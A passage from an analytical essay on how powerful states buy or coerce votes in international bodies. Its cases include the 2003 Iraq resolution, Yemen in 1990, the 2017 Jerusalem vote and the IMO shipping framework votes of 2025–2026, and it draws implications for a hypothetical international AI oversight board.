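Earlier research on international lenders mostly compared members with non-members, without looking at their votes, so it faces the same objections as the seat premium in US aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith credit Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland with showing that Council members received more from IMF programs and more World Bank projects. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that their IMF programs came with relatively few conditions. Easier conditions can be valuable in themselves, because a government may care more about avoiding spending cuts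 than about the size of a loan, and they are harder for outsiders to notice than a cash payment.

Countries other than the United States may also reward agreement. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of the dirty-work study, reported similar results for aid from France and the United Kingdom, but not for China or Russia. Later research on whether China rewards Council members is inconclusive, according to *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025).

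### Effects on the countries that receive the money

If elected members sell their votes, their citizens do not necessarily benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that income per person in member countries grew by 5.2 percent over the four years from the year of their election to two years after their term, compared with 8.7 percent in other countries. Members also became slightly less democratic on average, while other countries became slightly more so. Press restrictions increased by about three points more in member countries, on a 100-point scale.

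The harm appears to be concentrated in non-democracies. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith matched members with countries of similar population, income and level of democracy, non-democratic members grew by about five percentage points less over four years than similar countries outside the Council, while democratic members did no worse. Their explanation is that rulers who depend on a small group of supporters can spend the money on those supporters, while everyone else is harmed by the policies the ruler agreed to in exchange. The published version, *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2010), reports the same overall pattern.

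The finding on democracy is the weakest part, because countries that had become less democratic over the previous four years were more likely to win a seat. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith trace this to a group of mainly African countries and regard it as a coincidence, since African states generally take turns holding seats. Even if it is a coincidence, some members were already becoming less democratic before they received any money for their votes.

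In *Misplaced Blame*, Bashir and Lim (2013) challenged the explanation that extra aid harms Council members. They found that members whose aid did not rise during their terms also did badly, with the worst results again in non-democracies. The extra aid is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Bashir and Lim suggest that governments on the Council may adopt worse policies because they are less afraid of international sanctions. Alternatively, the selection process may favour countries that are about to do badly, for reasons researchers have not yet recognised.

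Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that aid is only one way to pay a government, and that a member whose aid does not rise may be able to borrow more instead. This is plausible given the evidence on IMF and World Bank loans, but it makes their theory much harder to disprove, because a critic would have to rule out every other kind of payment.

Bashir and Lim's second suggestion also matters for the seat premium. If countries tend to join the Council shortly before hard times, donors might increase aid because those countries need it. This could explain some of the average increase, but it would not easily explain why US aid rises so much more when the Council is in the news.

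### Would the vote have gone the other way?

None of these studies can show that money changed a particular vote, because nobody can observe how the member would have voted without it. To get closer to an answer, researchers would need to find cases where aid rose or fell for reasons unrelated to a country's politics, and check whether its votes changed. Chance partly determines which members serve during a crisis, but this does not solve the problem, because a crisis also changes the questions on which members vote.

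Council members also vote in the General Assembly, which allows a partial comparison. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no statistically significant shift towards the United States in a country's General Assembly votes during its Council term. The extra aid therefore does not seem to have bought general loyalty. It might have bought support on a few Council resolutions, if it bought anything.

The votes most worth buying may be missing from the records. Sponsors usually know where members stand before they call a vote, and they can withdraw a draft that would fail, as happened with the 2003 resolution on Iraq. Dreher and colleagues recorded 2,530 proposals, of which only 41, or 1.6 percent, failed simply because too few members supported them. The records also omit offers that governments refused, because no money followed.

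Most of the votes the United States might have paid for therefore did not change the result. Dreher and colleagues argue that these votes still have value because unanimity makes a Council decision more legitimate. They cite research in which unanimous resolutions raised American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points. A president might reasonably pay for the fifteenth yes vote for that reason, but the price would be a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for a deciding vote.

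The evidence on buyers who want to stop a decision is especially limited. Dreher and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at resolutions concerning Israel, where large majorities usually opposed the United States. But the United States can veto any resolution, so it would have been paying for other members to vote with it rather than for the outcome. A state trying to defeat a threshold finding on an AI board without a veto would have to win over enough members to change the outcome, and would probably value their votes more.

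Dreher and colleagues estimate a smaller average seat premium for US aid than Kuziemko and Werker, 18 percent rather than 59 percent. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. They are not directly comparable, because the newer study covers 1960 to 2015, excludes military aid and counts money paid out rather than authorised. Dreher and colleagues also found that the link between US aid and agreement on the Council was stronger in the 1960s and weaker in the 2000s. Their data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether the link has survived the changes in American aid policy since then.

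## Swing members and the failed Iraq resolution of 2003

In early 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain sought the Security Council's backing for an invasion of Iraq. They gave up on 17 March without calling a vote, so researchers have no votes to compare with aid or loans. But the record of the lobbying is unusually full, because Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2016) published details of many private calls between leaders.

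The draft resolution resembled a threshold finding. It gave Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation with weapons inspectors or be judged to have missed its final opportunity to disarm. Mexico asked what legal effect this would have. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, suggested replying that the judgement, combined with earlier resolutions, would authorise force. Governments voting on the draft would therefore have been deciding both a disputed fact and whether to authorise war.

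### Five votes out of six

The sponsors needed nine yes votes and had four, their own three and Bulgaria's. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria were opposed. As Gumbel (2003) pointed out in *Small fry at UN feel the heat from US*, that left Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, and the sponsors had to win five of these six.

The resolution's opponents needed only two of the six swing members to vote no or abstain. If each of the six had independently been 80 percent likely to vote yes, the sponsors would have had only about a 66 percent chance of winning the five votes they needed. Under a rule requiring a majority of members present and voting, with no veto, the sponsors could have won six to five with two of the swing members, provided the other four abstained.

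The sponsors wanted nine votes for the draft even though France could veto it, mainly because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed to persuade Parliament to approve military action. He thought he would have "a fighting chance" if a majority of the Council supported the draft but France or Russia blocked it. The US president, George W. Bush, told him the resolution was for Britain's benefit.

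On 12 March RFE/RL (2003) could identify only four supporters, but the sponsors' private counts were higher. On 10 March the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, counted seven solid votes and was unsure of Chile, Mexico and Pakistan, so he must have been relying on all three African members. A day earlier, Blair had told Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, that he thought he had eight votes. The French president, Jacques Chirac, meanwhile told Lagos that the Africans were "in the bag" for France. Blair and Chirac can't both have been right. Both had a reason to exaggerate, since an undecided government may not want to end up alone on the losing side.

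### What the six stood to gain or lose

Press reports at the time gave a good picture of what each government depended on:

| Member | Ties to the United States | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | Largest foreign investor; humanitarian aid | France was the second-largest investor |
| Cameroon | US support in a dispute with Nigeria over an oil-rich peninsula | French aid |
| Guinea | About $50 million a year in aid; military training | French aid |
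| Chile | A trade agreement awaiting signature | A public opposed to war |
| Mexico | Buyer of 85 percent of its exports; hopes of a migration deal | A public opposed to war |
| Pakistan | Loans; an alliance since the attacks of September 2001 | A public opposed to war, with strong anti-American feeling |

This kind of dependence does not show that anyone made an offer, and it predicted votes poorly. A Guardian survey reprinted as Dawn's *Where SC members stand* (2003) used it to predict that every undecided member except Pakistan would support the resolution, giving the sponsors exactly nine votes. But on 13 March Chile's foreign minister said her country could not support the text, according to MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* (2003).

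The best evidence of a threat concerns Chile. *El Pais on Bush, Aznar and Iraq* (Harper's 2007) translates a leaked Spanish record of a meeting on 22 February between Bush and the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar. In it, Bush says Lagos should know that the Senate had not yet approved the trade agreement and that "a negative attitude about this could put ratification in danger".

The record shows what Bush was willing to threaten, but not that anyone passed the threat on. Aznar did lobby Lagos, and Lagos replied that he would give any decision directly to Bush. In a 2006 interview with Vogler, in *Small-country power*, Heraldo Muñoz, then a minister in Lagos's government, said he had no evidence that anyone had told Chile what the consequences of a no vote would be.

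Muñoz later took a harsher view. *How to Make Friends and Influence People (Bush-Style)* (Lynch, 2008) reports that Muñoz's book accuses the Bush administration of threatening trade reprisals against friendly countries. He spoke of "veiled" warnings in an interview with Democracy Now! the same year (*In New Book, Chilean Ambassador to the UN Details Bush Admin’s Pre-War*) and cited the Spanish record, which had become public since his conversation with Vogler. His accusation may rest at least partly on that record, rather than on anything Chile heard in 2003, so the accusation and the record should not count as independent evidence.

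Chile also had some protection against the threat. Its chief trade negotiator, Osvaldo Rosales, told Vogler that Chile had concluded a nearly identical agreement with the European Union, so it could risk losing the American one. Muñoz added that Washington had invested political capital in the negotiations. Cancelling the agreement would have punished Chile but also done the United States some harm. When Bush asked Lagos on 11 March how he would vote, Lagos said no.

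The evidence on Mexico is much less specific. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, wrote in his diary that Bush said he was putting "enormous pressure" on the country, but Campbell did not record any terms. The Mexican president, Vicente Fox, asked for a deadline 45 days away. When Bush refused, Fox said he would study the papers further, and Bush later wrote that Fox never gave him an answer.

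Campbell summarized Blair as telling Bush that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was "with us but it was difficult for him". The Guardian survey mentioned generous American loan offers to Pakistan but did not say that they depended on the vote. In mid-March Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, was still publicly looking for common ground.

According to Salon (2007), Bush also told Aznar that Angola was receiving money from the Millennium Account, an American development fund, and could lose it if its president was not supportive. Congress did not establish that fund until 2004, so Angola could only have been hoping for the money. The US aid agency did approve $15.4 million for Angola in February 2003, just before the expected vote. But Angola was coming out of 30 years of conflict and had one of the world's worst humanitarian crises, which was reason enough to send aid.

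No comparable record exists of an offer to Cameroon or Guinea. Blair told Bush that Cameroon had promised its support and that Angola's support was solid too. Guinea's foreign minister, François Fall, denied that the United States had offered his country anything or pressured it, though he would have had good reason to deny it even if it were true. France lobbied all three African governments and sent its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, to visit them in March. The Iraq Inquiry's account of his trip does not indicate that he offered money.

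Joe Siegle, an Africa specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told RFE/RL that the three were signalling that a better aid package could win their votes. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Coalition of the Coerced?* records the White House's statement that Bush was not "offering quid pro quos". The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, claimed that almost all the governments supporting the war had joined because of coercion or bribery. Dawn quotes its report as counting any "implied threat" of harmful American action as coercion, a standard that almost any country dependent on the United States could meet.

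### Learning the price of a vote

A vote buyer needs to know what each government wants and what it fears losing. In January 2003 the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, asked its British counterpart to help spy on Security Council delegations. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British agency, leaked the request.

The Nation's *Remember When NSA Surveillance Was Used to Help Launch the Iraq War?* reproduces part of the memo in which the NSA asked how members planned to vote, what negotiating positions they were considering and what their "alliances/ dependencies" were. The Observer's original report, reprinted in Dawn as *Secret US campaign to win UN votes*, said the operation covered delegates' emails and their home and office telephones. According to Democracy Now!, the Observer named the six undecided delegations as the targets.

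Knowing a government's dependencies would help a vote buyer decide what to offer or threaten to take away. But the published passage doesn't mention payments, and a negotiator could use the same information to write a text that more members would accept. The delegations may not have been surprised. Akram said that spying "goes with the territory", as Democracy Now! reported, and Muñoz said Chile had dealt with the matter quietly.

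### Why the sponsors fell short

The sponsors' private vote count matched public opinion fairly well. Chile, Mexico and Pakistan, the three members Powell was unsure of, were the three where Gumbel reported vehement public opposition to war. The African governments Powell relied on faced few checks at home, which Siegle thought gave them more freedom to make deals. Vogler writes that refusing helped make Lagos one of Chile's most popular presidents ever. An American offer would have had to outweigh that gain.

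Six countries are too few to support a firm conclusion. Pakistan was under military rule, so its government's hesitation was not simply a response to voters. Chile and Mexico were also richer than the African members and less dependent on aid. Because the resolution was never put to a vote, nobody knows whether the African governments would have kept any promises they made.

The six also tried to act as a group. Angola's ambassador said they were seeking a consensus among themselves, and they worked on a compromise that would have given Iraq three more weeks to disarm. According to Muñoz, their meeting on 14 March broke up after the US ambassador, John Negroponte, called to warn that Washington would regard the proposal as a "hostile act". Muñoz was not yet at the UN, so his account is probably second-hand.

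If his account is right, the group gave its members little protection, because it collapsed at the first direct threat. But its collapse did not give the sponsors any votes. Chile published its own proposal, which the White House rejected within 21 minutes. Chile and Mexico did not need the other four to block the resolution. If both abstained, the sponsors could get no more than eight votes. Blair understood this and hoped that Lagos would help him win over Fox.

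Competing offers from France are a less convincing explanation. French aid and investment mattered most in the three African countries, but the sponsors thought they had won those countries' votes. There is no sign that France offered Chile or Mexico anything comparable.

France's veto probably mattered more than its money. On 27 February Lagos told Chirac that the United States would count a Chilean abstention as a vote against, whereas a French abstention would help Bush. Before accepting that consequence, he wanted to know whether France would use its veto, and Villepin confirmed the next day that it would. On 10 March Chirac said publicly that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances". The British ambassador in Paris thought France had calculated that this would make abstaining easier for the undecided members.

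Even if a veto was certain to defeat the resolution, a government that voted yes would still have endorsed an unpopular war, because the United States had made clear that it would invade without the Council's approval. The prospect of a veto therefore did not necessarily make a yes vote easier to sell. Blair later wrote that Lagos was reluctant to take part in a "token vote" that France would veto.

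The veto also reduced what the votes were worth to the sponsors. On 11 March the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, advised Blair not to call a vote on the draft if France was going to veto it, even if it had nine votes. He thought a formal defeat would leave Britain worse off than relying on Resolution 1441, which the Council had passed the previous November. Still, the veto cannot be the whole explanation, because Chirac expected the draft to fall short of nine votes. On an AI board without vetoes, a swing member could not count on another state to make its vote irrelevant.

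The sponsors were also unwilling to give Chile and Mexico more time, which was their main request. Lagos wanted another two or three weeks, but Bush thought even seven days was too long. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the US government was not prepared to let inspections continue or to give Blair more time to win support. Extra time would not have been a side payment, because it bore directly on the merits. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told Greenstock on 9 March that his team still had no clear evidence that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction.

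To win over Chile and Mexico, Britain proposed six tests of Iraq's cooperation. One required Iraq to surrender its mobile biological laboratories. Britain kept this test even though a British official had suggested dropping it because Britain probably could not prove the laboratories existed. Spain's foreign minister worried that Iraq might pass another test by producing 30 scientists for interview. A government had good reason to hold out for more inspections, whatever anyone offered it, because the evidence was so uncertain and the sponsors were uneasy about a test Iraq could pass.

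Roderic Lyne, the British ambassador in Moscow, wrote on 10 March that the United States had ignored Russian hints about "a price tag" since 2001 and had left it too late to make a deal for Russia's support. But such a deal would have removed only one of the likely vetoes.

### The trade agreement and the ambassadors

Chile kept its trade agreement with the United States, which the two governments signed in June 2003 and which took effect in January 2004. Bush's threat may have been a bluff, or he may have seen less reason to carry it out because Chile never had to vote against the United States. Yemen was a more worrying example for UN diplomats. Washington had cut about $70 million in aid to Yemen after it voted no on Iraq in 1990, as Global Policy Forum recalled.

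All six countries supported the United States in May 2003, when the Council lifted sanctions on Iraq and recognised the occupation by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. Dawn reported that James Paul of the Global Policy Forum, a campaign group, attributed the vote to threats and promises of oil fields. But France also voted yes, and the six could reasonably have wanted to end sanctions and start reconstruction.

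Paul also claimed that Chile had recalled its UN ambassador, Juan Gabriel Valdés, for showing too little enthusiasm for the American position. In his book, Muñoz accuses the Bush administration of seeking the recall of envoys who resisted it, according to Lynch. Muñoz was well placed to know about Valdés's removal, but he also replaced Valdés that June. If Washington did ask for the recall, Chile could agree to that far more easily than it could give up a trade agreement.

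Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, was still in his post in May 2003, when he spoke in favour of the resolution ending sanctions. Fox removed him that November, after he said publicly that the United States treated Mexico as its backyard. That remark is enough to explain his removal, with or without complaints from Washington about his position on Iraq.

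## Threats and punishment for votes against a great power

A powerful state can change many votes for very little money if other governments believe its threats, because it has to punish a voter only when a threat fails. A state that buys votes has to pay whenever the deal works.

### Why a threat can cost less than a payment

Suppose State A wants 20 governments to vote no. It can offer each of them $50 million or threaten each with a loss of $50 million. Each punishment it carries out would cost it $10 million in lost trade. If 18 governments comply, payments cost $900 million, while threats cost $20 million for punishing the two that refused. If only two comply, payments cost $100 million and threats cost $180 million. With these figures, threats are cheaper if at least four of the 20 comply.

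The calculation assumes that State A always carries out its threats. But punishing a government after the vote can't change the result and still costs $10 million, so State A has a reason to back down. Its main reason to go ahead is that other governments will take its next threat more seriously. Governments therefore look at whether it has punished anyone before.

State A also needs to know how each government voted, which it can learn from a show of hands or a roll call, and it needs a penalty it can impose quickly. A threat to refuse visas next week is more believable than a threat to cut an aid budget that a legislature has yet to approve.

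The risk to each government also depends on how many refuse. If State A can punish only five, a government that defies it alone is sure to lose $50 million. If all 20 defy it, each has a one in four chance of punishment, an expected loss of $12.5 million. The same threat can therefore deter everyone or hardly anyone, depending on what each government expects the others to do.

Threats often come with offers, as they did for India before its 2005 vote on Iran at the IAEA Board. Even if threats work at the time, they can cause resentment that later harms the threatening state.

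### Yemen in 1990

The best-known case of punishment for a Security Council vote is Yemen's. In November 1990 the United States wanted the Council to authorise force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, flew to Yemen on 22 November to ask President Ali Abdullah Saleh for Yemen's vote. In a passage from his memoir, reprinted as *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia* (Baker 1995), Baker writes that he wanted the Yemenis to know they would "pay a price" and were risking $70 million a year in American aid.

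Baker also objected to Yemen's push for a resolution to protect Palestinians in the territories occupied by Israel, which the United States expected to have to veto. Baker had little hope of changing Saleh's mind, and Saleh rejected his request in front of the press the same day. Yemen voted against the Iraq resolution on 29 November, but it passed.

Four weeks later James Paul interviewed Yemen's ambassador to the UN, Abdallah al-Ashtal, and asked him about a New York Times report in which an American official called Yemen's no "the most expensive vote you'll ever take". Al-Ashtal replied that there had been "all kinds of pressures and inducements" and mentioned Ethiopia, whose poor relations with Washington had suddenly improved. He did not say whether anyone had used the official's words to him.

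Accounts of the case often run the American and Saudi measures together, although Saudi Arabia acted first:

| Date in 1990 | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August | Saudi Arabia | Cut off aid to Yemen |
| Before 22 November | Saudi Arabia | Withdrew the residence and work privileges of Yemenis living there |
| 22 November | United States | Warned that $70 million a year in aid was at risk |
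| 29 November | Yemen | Voted no |
| After the vote | United States | Reportedly cut about $70 million in aid |

The Saudi measures did far more damage. Al-Ashtal said 900,000 Yemenis came home. Some may have returned after the vote, but Baker says the expulsions were already under way when he visited. Sheila Carapico, a political scientist writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, estimated that the crisis cost Yemen nearly $2 billion in 1990. That figure includes lost aid from Kuwait and Iraq, lost trade and tourism, and the embargo on Iraqi oil, so Saudi Arabia was not responsible for all of it.

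Saudi Arabia's measures against Yemen came before the vote, so they could not have been punishment for it. Baker and Carapico both attribute them to Yemen's wider position, including its criticism of the decision to invite foreign troops into Saudi Arabia. Yemen's earlier votes may also have contributed. Al-Ashtal said Yemen had voted for all the main resolutions, but according to Carapico it had not supported sanctions.

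The evidence that the United States punished Yemen for its vote is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Baker's account includes the warning but not the aid cut, which the Global Policy Forum reports. Carapico puts American development aid at about $30 million a year, plus $50 million in trade credits approved that January, so it is unclear what the $70 million cut covered. American aid workers also left Yemen as war approached, which would have interrupted some projects regardless of the vote.

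Yemen's refusal is easier to understand because Saudi Arabia had already imposed most of its penalties, and a threat works only while a government can still avoid the loss. The remaining $70 million was less than four percent of Carapico's estimate of what the crisis cost Yemen that year. Public opinion had also turned against Saudi Arabia, and she writes that the punishment mainly strengthened nationalist feeling.

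Baker was vaguer with Malaysia's foreign minister, who asked whether his country's position would affect its relations with the United States. Baker answered that the matter "should be important to you, Mr. Minister", and the room went silent. Malaysia voted yes. If the remark decided Malaysia's vote, the United States won it without giving anything in return. But Baker is the only source for the remark's effect, and he had reason to present himself as persuasive.

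### The Jerusalem votes of 2017

In December 2017 the United States made its threats in public. After President Donald Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, the other 14 members of the Security Council voted for a resolution rejecting the decision. The United States vetoed it, and the question went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

Before the Jerusalem vote, the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, said she would take the names of countries that supported the resolution. The German broadcaster DW's *Trump issues threat over Jerusalem vote* quotes Trump as saying of countries receiving American aid, "Let them vote against us. We'll save a lot."

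The resolution passed by 128 votes to nine, with 35 abstentions and 21 absences. DW reported that Guatemala, Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau and Togo joined the United States and Israel in voting no. If every government that abstained or was absent had also voted no, the vote would have been 128 to 65.

The largest recipients of US aid mostly ignored Trump's threat to cut it. Of the ten largest, all but Israel and Kenya voted for the resolution, and Kenya was absent, according to KSL's *Top US aid recipients ignore White House threat on UN vote*. The supporters included Afghanistan, for which the United States had set aside about $4.3 billion that year, and Egypt, which received about $1.4 billion, according to iNFOnews' *Trump threat to cut aid faces credibility test after UN vote*. Egypt and Jordan had peace treaties with Israel and risked unrest at home if they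 voted no. Cutting their aid would have harmed the interests it was meant to protect.

The Monkey Cage's *Did Trump try to lose today's United Nations vote on Israel?* (2017), published on the day of the vote, reported a quick statistical test. Countries receiving American aid worth at least 0.05 percent of their national income were somewhat more likely to vote no, abstain or stay away, but above that level the amount of aid made no difference. If governments had been weighing how much they could lose, those most dependent on aid should have been the most likely to give in.

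The Monkey Cage also compared the vote with 16 other resolutions on the Palestinian question that year. Most countries voted much as usual. The Philippines, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Jamaica and Fiji hardly ever voted with Israel but abstained this time, which makes them the most likely to have responded to the threat. Canada apparently switched from a no to an abstention to avoid looking like an American puppet. A private warning might have persuaded the first five countries to abstain without losing Canada's no vote.

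The administration's budget request for 2019, published two months later, contained no aid cuts based on the vote, Guttman reported in *Despite Threat, Trump Budget Keeps Aid To Countries Against Jerusalem Move*. The State Department's director of foreign assistance, Hari Sastry, called UN voting "one factor to consider among many", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's 2019 budget request includes $200 millon increase to Israel*. The administration may still have imposed smaller punishments that a budget request would not show, such as delaying a project or cancelling a visit.

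### Looking for punishment in the aid figures

*Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes* (Rose, 2018) describes a 1983 US law that required an annual report on how countries voted at the UN and restricted aid to those that consistently opposed the United States. Congress dropped the explicit restriction in 1990 but kept the report, which the government still publishes.

Rose's review of the research found mixed results overall. Several newer studies look only at the small share of votes that mattered to the United States. In 2016, for example, the State Department classed 14 of the General Assembly's 99 votes as important. These studies generally conclude that the United States uses aid sparingly but effectively to reward or punish votes.

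Punishment is hard to measure from aid figures, because a government that gives in to a threat votes as it was told and keeps its aid. Researchers see a cut only when a threat fails, so a year without cuts might mean that nobody made any threats or that every threat succeeded.

Carter and Stone (2015), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, asked whether democracies support the United States on important votes more often than other countries do because they share its views or because they are coerced. They modeled the vote and the aid decision as moves in a game in which governments anticipate how the United States will respond. They used the model to estimate separately how a government would prefer to vote, how vulnerable it is to pressure and how credible the link between votes and aid is.

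The findings depend heavily on how researchers model vote buying. In an unfinished draft, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2019), Chiou, Hug and Høyland re-ran earlier work and concluded that some of its findings probably came from a misspecified model. The University of Utah's *Aid for Vote?* (2021) reports that Eun Bin Chung and a co-author found that the United States gave more aid to countries with unfavourable positions after the Cold War. That is hard to reconcile with routine punishment, but would make sense if the United States was trying to win opponents over.

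Rose found that many aid recipients abstained or stayed away when the United States considered a vote important, perhaps to avoid taking a side and protect their aid. Depending on the voting rule, such abstentions and absences may be all a state needs to block a decision. A government can also explain an abstention to its own public far more easily than a no vote.

### The shipping vote of October 2025

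The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, makes rules for international shipping. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy and charge ships that exceeded the limits. It could have raised up to $15 billion a year from 2030, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025).

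This vote was on policy rather than a disputed fact, so governments were entitled to consider their own costs. But like an AI halt, the measure would have imposed an expensive restriction on a powerful industry, and one great power was determined to stop it.

The April vote approved the text, but the committee still had to adopt it at a special session in October. In August four members of the US cabinet issued *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues), which called the framework a global carbon tax. On 10 October, a week before the vote, the Secretaries of State, Energy and Transportation listed what might happen to countries that supported it:

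- The United States could bar ships flying their flags from its ports or charge those ships extra fees.
- It could restrict visas for their ships' crews and raise the fees.
- It could impose commercial penalties connected with US government contracts.
- It could put sanctions on officials who promoted the framework.

Container News' *U.S. Government Rejects Proposed IMO Global Carbon Tax on Shipping* lists these measures. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) also lists tariffs. Schuler writes that the U.S. administration aimed its threats especially at developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change.

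Several of these threats were more believable than the one over Jerusalem. A ban on ships or visas can take effect much faster than a change to an annual aid budget, and a ship ban can target vessels flying a particular country's flag. Publishing the list also took the United States almost no effort, since a single statement reached every member of the IMO. Paying even a few dozen governments for their votes would have required negotiating with each one.

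On 17 October the committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for one year without voting on the framework itself. Singapore had proposed the delay, and Saudi Arabia had called for a vote on it. ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* reports that it was a roll-call vote, so the United States could see how each government had voted.

Four governments could have reversed the result by switching from yes to no. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) notes that only yes and no votes counted, and that with 106 of them the motion needed 54. It received 57. With three switches it would still have passed, 54 to 52, but with four it would have failed in a 53 to 53 tie. If governments had moved from yes to abstention instead, it would have taken eight to produce a tie, at 49 votes each.

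If the adjournment had failed, the committee would still have had to vote on adopting the framework, and the framework's supporters were no longer sure that they could win convincingly. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year*, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could later overturn an adoption by objecting in writing. Countries with large ship registers therefore had more influence than their single votes suggest.

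### Who changed position

S&P Global names six governments that had backed the framework in April but did not vote against delay in October. It also describes some movement the other way:

| States | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China, India, Panama | For the framework | Voted for delay |
| Japan, Greece, Cyprus | For the framework | Abstained |
| Some Pacific island states | Abstained | Supported the framework |

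If all six had stayed with the framework's supporters and voted against delay, the motion would have failed by 54 votes to 55. S&P Global says that many other April supporters also voted for delay. Only 49 governments voted against it, so at least 14 of the 63 April supporters did not. The majority also included countries that had not declared a position.

One reason to think the threats worked is that so many governments changed position in only six months, during an American campaign against the framework. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond also writes in *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* that support weakened "amid" threats of retaliation. The Maritime Executive described growing reports of bullying and attempts to change delegates' minds that continued over lunch on the final day. Afterwards Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said the United States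 had "prevented" the tax.

No government in these accounts admits that it changed its vote out of fear. American officials wanted credit for the result, and campaigners for the framework had reason to blame intimidation rather than a lack of support. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk, is more cautious than either. It says that pressure influenced several governments but that others were unsure what each procedural vote would lead to.

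There is also good evidence that governments had economic objections of their own. According to S&P Global, standard ship fuel cost about $484 a tonne in Singapore in September 2025, while the equivalent amount of sustainable methanol cost about $1,897. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported in *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* that some of the largest oil tanker companies had "grave concerns" about the framework. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* describes how some Greek shipowners had invested heavily in ships that run on liquefied natural gas and sided with the framework's opponents. That could explain why Greece abstained, even if it was not threatened.

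But the industry was divided. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members represent about 80 percent of the world's merchant fleet, said it was disappointed by the delay. Cyprus's own shipping chamber later joined a call for a single set of global rules, because owners feared paying twice for the same emissions under national and regional schemes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Shipping climate deal under strain as IMO talks resume in London* (2026).

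The economic objections also do not easily explain the timing. Greece supported the framework in April, when Greek owners already had their gas-fuelled ships and clean fuel was already expensive. Governments may have found it easy to approve a draft in April, then looked harder at the costs once adoption would make it binding. The threats may also have swayed governments that already had doubts. This second explanation seems more likely for smaller states, but testing it properly would require comparing each country's two votes with its dependence on American ports.

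A single explanation is unlikely to cover every country that voted for delay. Panama has one of the world's largest ship registers, so a port ban based on ships' flags would have hurt it badly. China has much more power to retaliate, so its vote is harder to explain by fear.

The motion to postpone also made it easier to give in, because a government could vote for delay, avoid American penalties and still say that it supported the framework. Brazil's delegate warned that postponement would amount to rejection, but a government under pressure did not have to accept that. An AI board would face the same problem if a majority could postpone a threshold finding, so its rules would have to protect findings from procedural motions as well as from votes against them.

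### The weakened text of December 2026

The framework survived the first year of delay. It remained largely intact after another round of talks in September 2026, despite American and oil-producer efforts to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler 2026). *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (PortNews 2026) reports that a working group with nearly 1,400 registered participants then met from 23 to 27 November and failed to settle the remaining disputes. Several delegations now argued that the existing shipping treaty could not accommodate mandatory payments.

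The IMO had reserved 4 December to resume the special session and vote on adopting the Net-Zero Framework, but on 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee meeting. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) points out that only the special session could adopt the framework, so the change pushed any adoption into 2027. This was the second time the framework's opponents had avoided a vote on adoption.

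The committee approved a compromise text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes three main changes:

1. The framework had two levels of emissions target, with different charges for missing them. The new text starts with a single level that splits into two later, and it leaves both the date of the split and the targets open.
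2. Shipping companies could invest in projects that cut emissions instead of paying into a common fund. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because companies could earn returns on these investments, some might profit from missing their targets.
3. The measures would begin in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply by 2030.

Factors besides American pressure contributed to the outcome. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said the situation was "not the same as it was 18 months ago", and Dnews points to conflicts that had disrupted oil supplies and made governments more worried about energy. Some of the framework's supporters were also willing to wait. Tristan Smith, who leads the IMO delegation of the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, thought the more ambitious negotiators still believed they could get a stronger deal.

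By then China was again backing the framework, along with the European Union, Brazil and the small island states, according to Carbon Brief. That suggests China voted in October 2025 to delay the policy rather than to reject it, but the delay had given opponents another year to reopen the terms.

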